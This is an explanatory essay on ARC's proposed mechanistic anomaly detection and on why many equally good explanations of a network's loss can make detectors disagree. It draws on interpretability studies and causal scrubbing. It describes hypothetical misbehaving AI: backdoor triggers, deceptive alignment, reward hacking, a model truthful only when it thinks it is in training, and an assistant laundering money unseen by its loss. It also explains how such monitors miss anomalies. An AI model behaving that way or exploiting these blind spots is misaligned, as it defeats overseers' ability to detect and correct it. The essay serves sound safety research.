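# Non-unique explanations of a neural network's loss and their effect on anomaly detection

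## How an explanation of a network's loss becomes an anomaly detector

Mechanistic anomaly detection is a proposed way of catching an AI system that produces a good-looking answer for the wrong reason. It comes mainly from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano heads. The plan, roughly, is to work out why a neural network does well on its training data, then check whether the same reason explains each success on a new input. If it doesn't, the detector flags the input. Nobody has built such a detector in the form ARC had in mind. One obstacle is that many different explanations can account for the same good performance, and detectors based on different explanations might flag different inputs.

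A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input (a photograph, a passage of text, a plan of action) into an output (a label, the next word, a forecast). Its weights are the numbers that determine which function it is. They start out random, so the first outputs are useless. Training then adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does. The loss of a network M on an input x is written L(x, M(x)). The inputs come from a training distribution D, which produces some kinds of example often and others rarely. Training has succeeded when the average loss over D is small.

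A small average loss is a fact about a network's behaviour and doesn't explain how the weights produce it. A mechanistic explanation does so using only the weights and the inputs. Such an explanation should be possible for any behaviour of the network, because once the weights have their final values, how they were trained makes no further difference to the output. Christiano, who set out the anomaly detection idea in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), distinguishes this from the teleological explanation, which is that the network predicts well because its designers trained it to match reality. He sets teleological explanations aside, and only mechanistic ones are at issue here.

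### The diamond in the vault

Christiano's running example is a vault with a diamond in it, a set of cameras, and a network that predicts very accurately what the cameras will see over the next hour. The owners want to use those predictions to choose plans that keep the diamond safe. But a prediction that the cameras will show a diamond can be correct whether the diamond is still there or a thief has taken it and tampered with the cameras or left a fake in its place. The network's loss is low and its output looks the same in both cases.

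But if the network predicts the tampered footage correctly, something in its internal computation presumably tracks the tampering. A model's latent knowledge is what it represents about the world, whether or not its outputs show it. ARC calls the problem of extracting this knowledge "eliciting latent knowledge", the ELK of the title.

Suppose the owners have training data that they have carefully kept free of tampering. On that data, the network predicts a very specific pattern in which millions of pixels form a diamond, cameras at different angles agree, and it seems to be the same diamond from one moment to the next. Different networks could predict this pattern in different ways. A simple network might represent objects as basic things with stable properties, while a more elaborate one might contain something like a physics simulation, in which the permanence of objects is a complicated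 consequence of light bouncing off atoms.

The explanation of the elaborate network's predictions is that the image stays the same because photons keep reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the image still doesn't change, but the explanation no longer applies because the arrangement of atoms wasn't stable. The frames match because the robber studied the diamond and made something that reflects light in the same way. If someone tampers with the cameras, the explanation fails for a different reason, which is that photons from the diamond no longer produce the image.

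Christiano argues that the usual explanation fails even if the replica is perfect down to the last atom. Atoms normally stay put because small disturbances cannot dislodge them, but here someone engineered an enormous disturbance to leave everything as it was. He finds it plausible to define "not stealing the diamond" as any action after which the diamond stays on camera for the normal reason. This definition depends heavily on what "normal" means, and he concedes in the same post that ARC does not yet have an adequate notion of "explanation".

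### A guesser that uses only what it receives

Turning this idea into a procedure requires a way to compute whether an explanation covers an input. ARC's candidate is the heuristic estimator, a hypothetical algorithm that gives a best guess for a quantity without needing a proof. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) calls it G, for "guesser". G takes a mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments Π, and returns G(Y | Π), an estimate of Y based on those arguments.

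Mathematicians already reason like this. Roughly one in a billion whole numbers near e to the power of a billion is prime, so a trillion consecutive numbers of that size should contain about 1,000 primes. Mathematicians can be quite sure that the true count is between 500 and 2,000, even though there may be no way to prove it without brute force.

The detector depends on how G's estimate changes as arguments are added to Π, which the paper illustrates with a toy example. Let Y be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the twenty numbers √101, √102, ..., √120. With no arguments, each digit could be anything from 0 to 9, with an average of 4.5, so G should return 20 × 4.5 = 90. Adding a proof that the sixth decimal digit of √101 is 5 changes the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. A proof that the next digit is 4 brings it back to 90. Once Π holds all twenty proofs, the estimate is the exact sum,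 78.

Although calculating twenty digits is trivial, G is supposed to return 90 until it is given arguments, because it makes none of its own. Christiano and colleagues compare it to a proof checker, which checks the proof it receives and does not search for a better one. They also want G to respect proofs, meaning that if Π contains a proof that Y lies between two bounds, the estimate must lie between them too.

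Now let Y be the average loss of a trained network M. The weights appear in the expression, just as √101 did, but without arguments, G is given no information about how they fit together. G should therefore treat M as if it were randomly initialised, just as it treated each digit of √101 as if it might be anything. A random network performs badly, so the estimate should be high. For a classifier that sorts images into ten categories, with the usual loss function, guessing gives a loss of about 2.3 per image. Adding arguments about structure in the weights should bring the estimate down towards the true loss. The explained loss is the value that G returns for the average training loss, given Π. The closer it is to the true low loss, the better the explanation.

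All this describes how G should behave. Nobody has written such an algorithm for real networks, and Christiano and colleagues list finding one as an open problem, including how it should merge several arguments into one estimate.

### The detection rule

Given a G, the rule that Christiano and colleagues propose is short.

1. Take a network M with a low average loss on D, and find a set of arguments Π such that G(average loss on D | Π) is also low. Π then explains why M does well in training.
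2. Take a new input x\*, possibly from outside D, on which the network's actual loss is again low.
3. Compute G(loss on x\* | Π), with the same Π as before.
4. If the estimate is low, and so correct, let x\* pass. If it is high, and so wrong, flag x\*.

The signal in the last step is an error in G's estimate. G estimated a high loss but M's actual loss was low, so something that Π leaves out must have produced the low loss. An input on which M gets low loss for a different reason than on its training data is a mechanistic anomaly.

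As an invented example, suppose the image classifier has a true average loss of 0.05, and Π lowers the explained loss from 2.3 to 0.10. The network's actual loss is 0.03 on each of two new photographs. If G returns 0.12 for the first and 2.1 for the second, the detector passes the first and flags the second. The rule uses only the terms "low" and "high", so anyone building the detector would have to choose a cut-off to handle a value such as 0.9.

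The rule concerns only inputs with low loss, because a high loss is already a warning. The danger is a low loss on an input where the loss function has missed something. Christiano and colleagues imagine a financial assistant that buys stocks and moves money between accounts. Its loss is low on D because it makes good financial decisions, but low on x\* because it has set up a money-laundering scheme that L does not detect.

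Everything here depends on keeping G inside Π. The loss on x\* is no mystery, after all: anyone can run the network once and measure it. If G could do the same, step 3 would always return the true loss, which is low by the choice of x\* in step 2, and the detector would never flag anything. Respect for proofs leads to the same result by another route. Put a full record of the network's computation on x\* into Π, along with the resulting loss, and G has to return that loss. So Π has to be settled before x\* arrives. (For safe distillation, a related application in the same paper, the authors do give G a record of one network's computation, but the quantity they want there is the output of a second, slower network.)

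G could also fail through extrapolation. Suppose it measured a low loss for M on a thousand samples from D and inferred that the average loss over D was low. This inference would be statistically sound and would give the right explained loss without describing any mechanism. But it would also let through any x\* that resembled the samples, whatever the network was doing internally. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an overview ARC published in 2026, Michael Winer explains that ARC now prohibits assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

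He illustrates this with the whole numbers up to 2³⁰. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. A sampling estimator would check m of the numbers and divide the sum of their scores by m. A mechanistic estimator divides the same sum by 2³⁰, because it treats each score as information about that number alone and keeps its default guess of zero for every number it hasn't checked. The example with the digits of √101 to √120 worked the same way.

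G must work out what the mechanisms in Π imply for a new input x\* that played no part in finding them. It must do this with less work than running the network, and without generalising from samples. For an average over D, it might follow statistical properties of the inputs through the network layer by layer. A procedure for a single input is much harder to picture, and the papers do not supply one.

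### Strange inputs and strange mechanisms

Christiano wants to detect inputs that the network handles in an unusual way, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for inputs that are themselves unusual. He notes that a network might behave anomalously on an innocuous example from D and normally on an outlier. For example, a photograph of an aeroplane in odd lighting is an unusual input, but if the network still recognises the plane by its wings, it is using its normal mechanism.

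His 2022 version of the problem is also a little more general than the rule above. It applies to any numerical function f of the input, such as the loss or whether the model predicts that the diamond will appear safe. The task is to find how much of the gap between f(x\*) and the training average of f comes from the same reasons that make f vary in training. The answer is a matter of degree, and a yes-or-no verdict comes afterwards.

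Backdoors are the cleanest test cases. An attacker trains a network to behave normally except when a hidden trigger appears in the input. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that outputs "aeroplane" either because the picture has the features of an aeroplane or because it contains a small checkerboard pattern. The output is the same in both cases, but the experimenter knows there are two mechanisms because they put the second one there.

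ARC also suggested cases without an attacker. In one, a language model has written that an event took place at 12:03, and now writes that another took place at 12:04. It may represent the events as a minute apart, or the second as scheduled almost exactly a day after the first. Another case uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, in which small patterns called gliders travel diagonally. Two sensors sit at different points on a diagonal. In training, whenever the far sensor fires exactly 200 steps after the near one, it is because one glider has passed over both. In the anomaly, two separate gliders, each normal on its own, happen to trigger the sensors 200 steps apart, so the readings are the same as in training.

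Keenan and colleagues show that one can pursue anomaly detection without a heuristic estimator. They take a small set of trusted inputs on which the network is known to behave normally, slightly perturb the weights many times, and record how the loss changes on each trusted input and on the test input. If the losses rise and fall together, the inputs probably depend on the same mechanism in the weights. If the test input's loss moves differently, the method flags that input. Inputs in deployment come without correct labels, so they measure the loss against the unperturbed network's own answer. Practical detectors like this one replace the explanation Π with a collection of examples, so they provide evidence about whether mechanisms can be told apart, but not about whether an explanation of the loss is the right tool for doing so.

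### Where ARC's proposal stands

In 2022, anomaly detection was close to the centre of ARC's work. Christiano estimated that about a third of its research went to formalising explanations and another third to turning them into anomaly detectors. According to an older ARC research page, the purpose of formalising explanations was to detect novel inputs that may lead to anomalous behaviour.

By 2026, ARC had mostly set this work aside while it tried to understand why models get low loss in the first place. Winer's overview, which he wrote in his own name and not on ARC's behalf, lists anomaly detection as the last of the agenda's five ingredients and the only optional one. He thinks a working version would solve both deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well in training for the sake of some other goal, and reward hacking, where it earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring.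 But he reports that "nobody has managed to turn it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture", let alone offered serious evidence for it. He cannot say how it would work and doesn't get the sense that anyone else at ARC can either, though many of his colleagues remain optimistic.

That reordering makes sense given the rule, since step 1 needs an explanation before step 3 can use it. ARC currently has an algorithm for multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network, that estimates their average output over random inputs with less compute than sampling. Its accuracy is guaranteed only on average over random settings of the weights. This makes it fairly close to a G with no arguments, an estimator that is right about typical untrained networks. A trained network can be many standard deviations from such an estimate, and the arguments in Π would have to account for the difference. Winer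 writes that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial case of how to identify the structure behind this difference and give it to the estimator.

Christiano has since returned to ARC as executive director, and in *Returning to ARC* (2026) he describes a plan with the same priorities. ARC will look for mechanistic explanations of how networks behave in training and use them to predict how a model will behave elsewhere, for example that it tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. ARC would use those predictions to design a better loss function. Christiano thinks it very likely that good explanations exist for all computational phenomena, but he puts the chance that finding them for neural networks is tractable at below 50%. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete.

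In a footnote to that post, Christiano says he still believes the older idea that explanations would help researchers define a loss function in terms of the causes behind what they observe, which is the intuition of the vault story. ARC has not spent much time on this idea lately because finding explanations at all is probably the bottleneck. Nobody has shown that the detector cannot work, and doing so would be hard because there is no precise claim to refute.

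### "A set of arguments"

Christiano's 2022 post uses "the normal reason π" and "a mechanistic explanation π" as if they were interchangeable. The 2024 rule uses only the indefinite form, calling for *a* set of arguments Π that makes the estimate low. The only condition on Π in step 1 is on the average over D. Step 3 then applies Π to a single input that may lie well outside D, and the condition does not determine the estimate there.

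The square roots show how wide the gap can be. The twenty proofs give the sum exactly but leave the guess for √122 unchanged at 4.5. Likewise, for a finite training set, a Π that computed the loss on every example would explain the average perfectly but give G no information about new inputs, so the detector would flag all of them. ARC has proposed penalizing such exhaustive arguments through a method called surprise accounting. At the other extreme, an explanation of the vault footage consisting only of "each frame resembles the one before" would cover the theft just as well as it covers the ordinary case.

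Christiano and colleagues call the search for Π one of the most important and difficult questions for the approach. They suggest learning it by gradient descent, the same step-by-step adjustment that trains the network, perhaps while M is being trained. Such a search returns a set of arguments that scores well. If several sets score equally well, the verdict on x\* could depend on which one the search finds.

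## Why the same training loss has many explanations

To see how a search for Π can end in a tie, take one trained network M, one training distribution D and one estimator G, and keep all three fixed. Two sets of arguments, Π₁ and Π₂, are equally good explanations if their explained losses are equal, or at least no further apart than some tolerance δ:

|G(average loss on D | Π₁) − G(average loss on D | Π₂)| ≤ δ

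The image classifier in the earlier example had a true average loss of 0.05, and its Π lowered the explained loss to 0.10. With a tolerance of 0.02, another set of arguments that lowered it to 0.11 would count as equally good. Some tolerance is necessary because gradient descent usually stops only near the best answer, and it would be odd to reject an explanation for being 0.001 worse.

Two explanations can be equally good even if both are poor and they have little in common. In the digit example from Christiano and colleagues, G should estimate 90 with no arguments. It should return to 90 after proofs of the first two digits, because those digits, 5 and 4, add up to the same total as two default guesses of 4.5. Neither estimate is close to the true sum of 78. The estimates also use different values for the first digit, 4.5 without the proofs and 5 with them.

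The definition covers explanations of a single network. Two networks that start from different random weights can reach the same loss through quite different mechanisms, and so can two settings of the weights along a direction in which the loss is flat. Explanations differ in these cases because the mechanisms differ. A detector monitors one network with fixed weights, so only ties between explanations of that network matter here.

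### Where ties come from

Redundancy is one reason the same loss can have many explanations. Suppose a network contains three copies of a circuit (some of its neurons and the connections between them) that recognises aeroplanes, and the output follows the majority. If copies 1 and 2 are right, the output is right whatever copy 3 does. An explanation Π that describes only copies 1 and 2 therefore fully accounts for the low loss. So does one that describes only 1 and 3, or only 2 and 3, and all three explanations are true. The number of such explanations grows quickly with the number of copies. With 21 copies, any 11 are enough, and there are 352,716 ways to choose them.

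Two explanations can also give the same loss estimate when they describe one mechanism at different levels of detail. Suppose part of a network receives four numbers and passes on the largest. We could show this by checking every possible input. We could also trace the weights and find that this part compares the numbers in pairs, then compares the larger number from each pair. Both arguments support the same estimate of the loss, but the first, coarser one would also hold for a network that went through the numbers from left to right.

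A less obvious source of multiple explanations is the default that G applies to whatever the arguments leave out. Christiano and colleagues want G to treat two parts of an expression as independent unless an argument includes a relationship between them. Suppose a classifier has three detectors, each of which misses 10% of aeroplanes, and it fails only when all three miss the same one. If G treats them all as independent, it estimates a failure rate of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. In fact, detectors 1 and 2 miss together on 5% of aeroplanes, and so do detectors 2 and 3. An argument that includes only the link between 1 and 2 gives 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5%, and so does one that includes only the link between 2 and 3. If the true failure rate is 0.5%, which these miss rates allow, both estimates are correct, though each argument leaves out the relationship the other uses.

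Finally, an average hides any mechanism that barely changes it. If one training image in a million contains the trigger for a backdoor, and the backdoor changes the loss on that image by 2.3, the average changes by 0.0000023. Explanations with and without the backdoor will match the average loss equally well at any sensible tolerance. A mechanism can also be active on every image and leave the average unchanged, for example by lowering the loss by 0.4 on half of the images and raising it by 0.4 on the other half.

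### Many proofs about one small transformer

Those examples are invented, but Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) scored many arguments about the same real network in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, a project that ARC funded. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, a task they call Max-of-K, here with K = 4. The networks were right on 99.92% of sequences on average.

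Each network had a single attention head, a component that determines how much each number in the sequence contributes to the output. Gross and colleagues examined the weights of one network and found that the attention a number receives grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in its value. The head copies each number in proportion to the attention it receives, so the largest usually dominates the output. Summary statistics for the other networks were consistent with this explanation.

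They used this account to prove lower bounds on accuracy, with 102 different proof strategies. They measured the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations it takes to compute the bound. Four of the strategies gave these averages over the 151 networks:

| Proof strategy | Operations (approximate) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
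| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without an averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9% |

The brute-force proof runs the network on all 16.8 million possible sequences and requires no understanding of it. The cubic proof relies on the network's output splitting into separate paths. Because of this, if the network is right on certain simple sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on more varied ones. That leaves far fewer cases to check, and their number grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. The sub-cubic proofs replace parts of the computation with simpler approximations, assuming the largest possible errors. They are shorter still, but they guarantee less. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be tighter on networks that the approximation fitted better.

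The proofs in the last two rows of the table use the same understanding of the mechanism and require about the same amount of computation, but they differ in how they bound a sum of two quantities that share a variable. The cruder proof takes the worst case of each quantity separately, even if the two worst cases could never occur together. The better proof first separates out the average of one quantity, which doubles the guarantee. A score of this kind therefore depends partly on how skilfully someone wrote the proof, as well as on how much of the mechanism it captures.

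Some strategies also nearly tie. One that approximates only the attention circuit guarantees 28.4% on average, and another that also simplifies the direct path around the attention head guarantees 28.3%. But any understanding the strategies use comes from one interpretation, in which the network attends to large numbers and copies them. The study is therefore good evidence that one mechanism can support many arguments at different levels of detail, but not that there are rival mechanisms.

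The bounds are also on worst-case accuracy, whereas an explained loss is a best guess. When Gross and colleagues approximated three matrices in the attention circuit separately, each error was small, but they had to assume the errors combined in the worst possible way. This made the total orders of magnitude too large and the guarantee useless. They suggest moving to heuristic guarantees about the typical case, which is the role ARC intends for G.

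### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether mechanistic interpretability is identifiable, a term they borrow from statistics to mean that only one explanation of a given behaviour meets the field's own standards. They looked for competing explanations in networks small enough to list the candidates.

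The main example from Méloux and colleagues is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. They tested every possible circuit, meaning a part of the network run without the rest, and found 85 that computed XOR without error. They then tried to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, in a way that was consistent with the gates feeding into it. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in total.

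They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for a place in the network to put it. To test a placement, they ran the network on one input, overwrote some neurons with their values from another input, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They tried only two algorithms in this network, and both had placements with a perfect score, 159 in total.

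Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The circuit counts are lower bounds because Méloux and colleagues skipped the densest circuits to keep the search manageable.

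Much of the surplus of explanations seems to remain even when training is more complete. Lowering the loss at which training stopped, from 0.1 down to 0.000001, left modestly fewer valid algorithms at the lowest settings but did not significantly change the number of placements per algorithm. Training one network on several logic gates at once had a larger effect, with the number of explanations falling as gates were added, up to about four. This complicates any extrapolation to language models, which are far larger than these networks but are also trained on far more tasks.

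Méloux and colleagues also tested a larger network, which tells handwritten zeros from ones. They searched only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. Each could complete a circuit for the whole network, provided the earlier layers contain at least one valid circuit to attach it to. These results are suggestive, but XOR has only four possible inputs (apart from added noise), and telling zeros from ones isn't hard either. Matching such simple behaviour by accident is much easier than accounting for the loss of a language model.

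### Larger models

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) presents evidence that non-identifiability persists beyond toy models. In tests on Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion weights, controlled changes to the inputs led the search algorithm to return circuits that had different structures but were functionally interchangeable.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a theoretical reason. If a circuit is a subset of a model's connections, each added connection doubles the number of possible circuits, so 40 connections give more than a trillion. Each subset contributes some total to the output. With so many subsets, some totals will be nearly equal, and a small difference between them won't change the answer if the right one leads by a clear margin. The paper proves that several circuits with little overlap reproduce the same behaviour to within a small error. The proof doesn't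 establish how often a real search would find them.

The choices researchers make before searching for a circuit also affect the result. *Certified Circuits* (2026) warns that replacing the examples that define a concept with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. The result also depends on whether circuits are made of whole components or single neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components change little between examples of a task but overlap heavily with the circuits for other tasks. Circuits made of single neurons are specific to their task but vary between examples.

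### Causal scrubbing

None of these studies computes an explained loss in ARC's sense, because nobody has a working G. The closest practical substitute is probably Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), which ARC's ideas strongly influenced. It scores a hypothesis about a network by how much of the network's performance remains after researchers randomise everything that shouldn't matter under the hypothesis.

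Take a network that reads three numbers. The hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second number, and part D checks whether at least one of these conditions holds. The third number is irrelevant. If this is right, then on the input (5, 6, 7) it should be safe to replace the activation of A with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is greater than 3 in both. The activations of irrelevant parts can come from any input at all. Causal scrubbing makes as many of these replacements at once as the hypothesis allows, working back from the output, and then measures the loss:

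loss recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − original loss)

The shuffled loss is the network's loss after randomly reassigning the correct answers. A score of 100% means the replacements did not raise the loss on average, and 0% means the scrubbed network's loss is no better than the shuffled loss.

Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that checks whether a sequence of brackets is balanced. Two different hypotheses had similar scores. One described in detail how the network compares the number of opening and closing brackets, and it recovered 88% of the loss. The other described in detail how the network checks that no bracket closes too early, and it recovered 84%. A hypothesis that included both sets of details recovered only 72%, because more specific claims permit more replacements, each of which can disrupt the network's computation.

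Causal scrubbing can detect errors in a hypothesis. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tested it on artificial programs whose workings the researchers already knew. For one program, which adds four digits in a fixed order, they tried hypotheses with all 24 possible orders. The more of the order a hypothesis got wrong, the higher its scrubbed loss.

But the same researchers found wrong hypotheses with perfect scores. One of their programs adds up a list of numbers, the last of which is always +1 or −1, and then adds 2 by mistake, so its average error is 2. Under the false hypothesis that the last number is irrelevant, scrubbing replaces it at random. In a quarter of cases, a −1 replaces a +1 and cancels the mistake, leaving an error of 0. In another quarter, a +1 replaces a −1 and the error rises to 4. In the remaining half, nothing changes. The average is still 2, so the hypothesis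 recovers 100% of the loss. The researchers recommend looking at the loss on each input separately, which would expose the problem.

Some explanations would still be tied after that remedy. Mergesort and Quicksort are different procedures for sorting a list, but if a hypothesis treats the sorting part of a network as a single step, causal scrubbing cannot show which one the network uses. It also cannot distinguish between two features that always occur together in the data. For example, if every photograph of an aeroplane in the dataset had a blue sky, and no other photograph did, a wing detector and a sky detector would permit exactly the same replacements.

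The experimenter also has to decide what counts as random, which amounts to deciding what to presume independent. An appendix to *Causal scrubbing* describes replacing four irrelevant activations with values taken from one, two or four other inputs. It presents all three options as reasonable tests of subtly different hypotheses.

Setting an activation to zero, another common way to test whether it matters, can give yet another answer. The appendix describes an imaginary network in which a backup module takes over whenever the main module's activation is zero. Setting that activation to zero therefore makes the main module appear irrelevant, but replacing it with an activation from another input lowers performance. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a real case in which the two tests disagreed completely about the same neurons.

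In practice, few hypotheses recover close to 100% of the loss. Redwood Research's first hypothesis about how a small language model continues repeated patterns recovered 35%, and a much more elaborate one recovered 86%. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, later said he didn't think anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of how a non-toy model works inside. If so, any explanations that tie in large models will be incomplete, and they can be incomplete in many different ways.

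### Restatements and real differences

Some of these alternatives are the same explanation in different words. In an appendix, Méloux and colleagues list four valid formulas for another XOR network. One combines "not both" with "at least one", and another negates "both or neither". These two are logically equivalent and occupy the same neurons, differing only in whether a given value of a neuron stands for "both" or "not both". Counting them as two algorithms overstates the problem. But in each formula, one of the steps can be assigned to either of two neurons, which is a difference about the network rather than the wording.

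Méloux and colleagues regard two explanations as incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify in the same way, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. They concede that a unique explanation may be unnecessary if the goal is only to predict or control behaviour. In physics, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics start from different basic quantities but make identical predictions. If rival explanations of a network always made identical predictions too, a detector could use whichever was most convenient.

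Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a stricter test than matching outputs. They consider an explanation faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer. This test would distinguish Mergesort from Quicksort but treat the two equivalent XOR formulas as the same. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) similarly recommends comparing implementations, because they consist of real numbers and so have natural distance measures, which symbolic descriptions lack.

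But matching the intermediate steps doesn't break ties between explanations that leave out different parts of the network. In the network with three copies of an aeroplane circuit, one explanation might cover copies 1 and 2 and another copies 1 and 3, and each can perfectly match the activations of the copies it covers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that every network has a single idealised explanation in terms of its internal structure. Both of these explanations could be fragments of it, but a detector would still have to work with a fragment.

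For anomaly detection, a more useful test is whether two explanations ever lead to different estimates for the same input. They differ in substance if there is some x\* for which G(loss on x\* | Π₁) is low and G(loss on x\* | Π₂) is high. By this test, the XOR formulas should count as restatements of each other, since they describe the same computation on every input, while the explanations of the three-copy network should count as different. If only copy 3 gets an unusual photograph wrong, the majority is still right. An explanation that covers copies 1 and 2 predicts this, but one that covers copies 1 and 3 leaves the vote tied, so it doesn't determine the outcome.

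Even whether a restated explanation counts as a different one depends on G. Christiano and colleagues require G to estimate the constant 2 correctly, but not to return 4 for 2 · 2 without an argument. G makes no deductions beyond the arguments it is given, so it might produce different estimates from two logically equivalent sets of arguments unless another argument establishes the equivalence.

Two explanations can have equal explained losses on D and still differ arbitrarily on other inputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the more general point that explanations that fit the observed data equally well can make arbitrarily different claims about unseen data. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* concludes that, for safety, an interpretation "is only as reassuring as the most malicious implementation compatible with it".

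## When equally good explanations disagree about an input

Equally good explanations can lead to opposite verdicts about an input even in a network with only two parts. In this invented example, each part, or pathway, either fires on a given input or doesn't. The network outputs 1 if pathway 1, pathway 2 or both fire, and 0 otherwise. Its loss is 1 minus the output. Both pathways fire on every training input, so the output is always 1 and the loss is 0 on the training data.

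The loss is 1 only if both pathways stay silent. G treats the pathways as independent and estimates the loss by multiplying their probabilities of staying silent. Suppose that, by default, G assigns a pathway that no argument covers a 0.1 probability of firing and a 0.9 probability of staying silent. With no explanation, the estimated loss is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

Let Π₁ be a full account of pathway 1 that leaves out pathway 2. From Π₁, G can compute whether pathway 1 fires on any given input. Pathway 1 fires on every training input, so the estimated loss there is 0 × 0.9 = 0. Let Π₂ be a similar account of pathway 2 that leaves out pathway 1. Its estimated loss on every training input is 0.9 × 0 = 0. Both explained losses equal the true loss, so both explanations are perfect by the detection rule's standard.

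Now consider a new input x\* on which only pathway 2 fires. The network outputs 1 and its loss is 0. With Π₁, G determines that pathway 1 does not fire and uses the default for pathway 2, so its estimate is 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 and the detector flags x\*. With Π₂, the estimate is 0.9 × 0 = 0 and the detector does not flag x\*. On another input y\*, where only pathway 1 fires, the detector flags y\* with Π₂ but not with Π₁.

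| Input | Pathways that fire | Actual loss | Estimate from Π₁ | Estimate from Π₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any training input | 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 (pass) | 0 (pass) |
| x\* | 2 only | 0 | 0.9 (flag) | 0 (pass) |
| y\* | 1 only | 0 | 0 (pass) | 0.9 (flag) |

Which detector is right depends on what the pathways do. Suppose the owners of a vault use the network to predict whether their cameras will show a diamond, and an output of 1 means that they will. Pathway 1 fires when the network represents a real diamond in the vault, and pathway 2 fires when the current footage contains the image of one. On x\*, a thief has replaced the diamond with a fake, and only the detector based on Π₁ catches the theft. On y\*, the diamond is in place but a guard is standing in front of the camera, so the flag from the detector based on Π₂ is a false alarm.

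Suppose instead that the network recognises aeroplanes, using pathway 1 for wings and pathway 2 for tails, and that the wings in x\* are outside the frame. The flag from Π₁ is now the false alarm, although every number is the same as before. The explained losses and the estimates for x\* are therefore not enough to determine which detector to trust.

Keenan and colleagues settle such cases by defining a mechanism as anomalous only if it is absent from their trusted inputs. Pathway 2 fires on every trusted input, so x\* would count as normal whatever the pathway does, which is correct in the aeroplane example but wrong in the vault example.

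The results also depend on G's default for unexplained pathways. If G assigned probability q to an unexplained pathway firing, its estimate for x\* from Π₁ would be 1 − q. With q = 0.6 and a threshold of 0.5, both detectors would pass both inputs. But such an optimistic estimator would put the training loss at 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 before receiving any explanation, leaving little room for an explanation to lower the estimate.

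### A circuit that accepts for two reasons

The same problem arises in a circuit that is easy to check by hand. Neyman's doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), which includes work done at ARC, describes a circuit C that takes three positive whole numbers a, b and c and accepts them (outputs 1) if max(a, b) = max(b, c). This can happen because b is at least as large as a and c, which makes both maxima b, or because a = c.

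When a, b and c are drawn at random from a large range, b is the largest about a third of the time, while a = c is extremely rare. Let π be a proof that C accepts whenever b is at least as large as a and c. Given only π, a good estimator should return 1 for (3, 7, 5) and a value close to 0 for (7, 3, 7), even though C accepts both. It would distinguish the usual reason for accepting from the unusual one.

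That verdict depends on using π as the explanation. If the numbers run from 1 to 1,000, π accounts for an acceptance rate of 33.38% (taking G's estimate for everything else as zero). Adding a proof that C also accepts whenever a = c raises the rate to 33.43%. With a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points, the two explanations count as equally good, but (7, 3, 7) passes under the longer one.

A different choice of training data reproduces the two-pathway network exactly. If every training input is a triple like (3, 7, 3), where b is the largest and a = c, either fact alone explains why C always accepts. A detector based on b being the largest would flag (7, 3, 7) and pass (3, 7, 5), while one based on a = c would do the reverse.

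### What a low explained loss guarantees

The two detectors in the first example agreed on every training input. A low explained loss guarantees some agreement of this kind under two assumptions about G. G must be linear, so that its estimate of an average is the average of its separate estimates. It must also never return a negative estimate for a loss, since a loss of this kind cannot be negative.

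Take a training set of 1,000 images and an explained loss of 0.01. By linearity, the 1,000 separate estimates add up to 10. If the detector flags every image with an estimate of at least 0.5, each flag uses up at least 0.5 of that total, and no other image can offset it with a negative estimate. The detector can therefore flag at most 20 images, or 2%. In general, write δ for the explained loss (in the previous section it was the tolerance for a tie) and t for the threshold. Then:

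share of training inputs that a detector flags ≤ δ / t

This is Markov's inequality, a standard limit on how often a non-negative quantity can be large. Two detectors can disagree about a training input only if one of them flags it. If both explained losses are at most δ, then:

share of training inputs on which two detectors disagree ≤ 2δ / t

With δ = 0.01 and t = 0.5, the limit is 4%. The two detectors could reach it by flagging separate sets of 20 images, so these assumptions don't imply a tighter bound.

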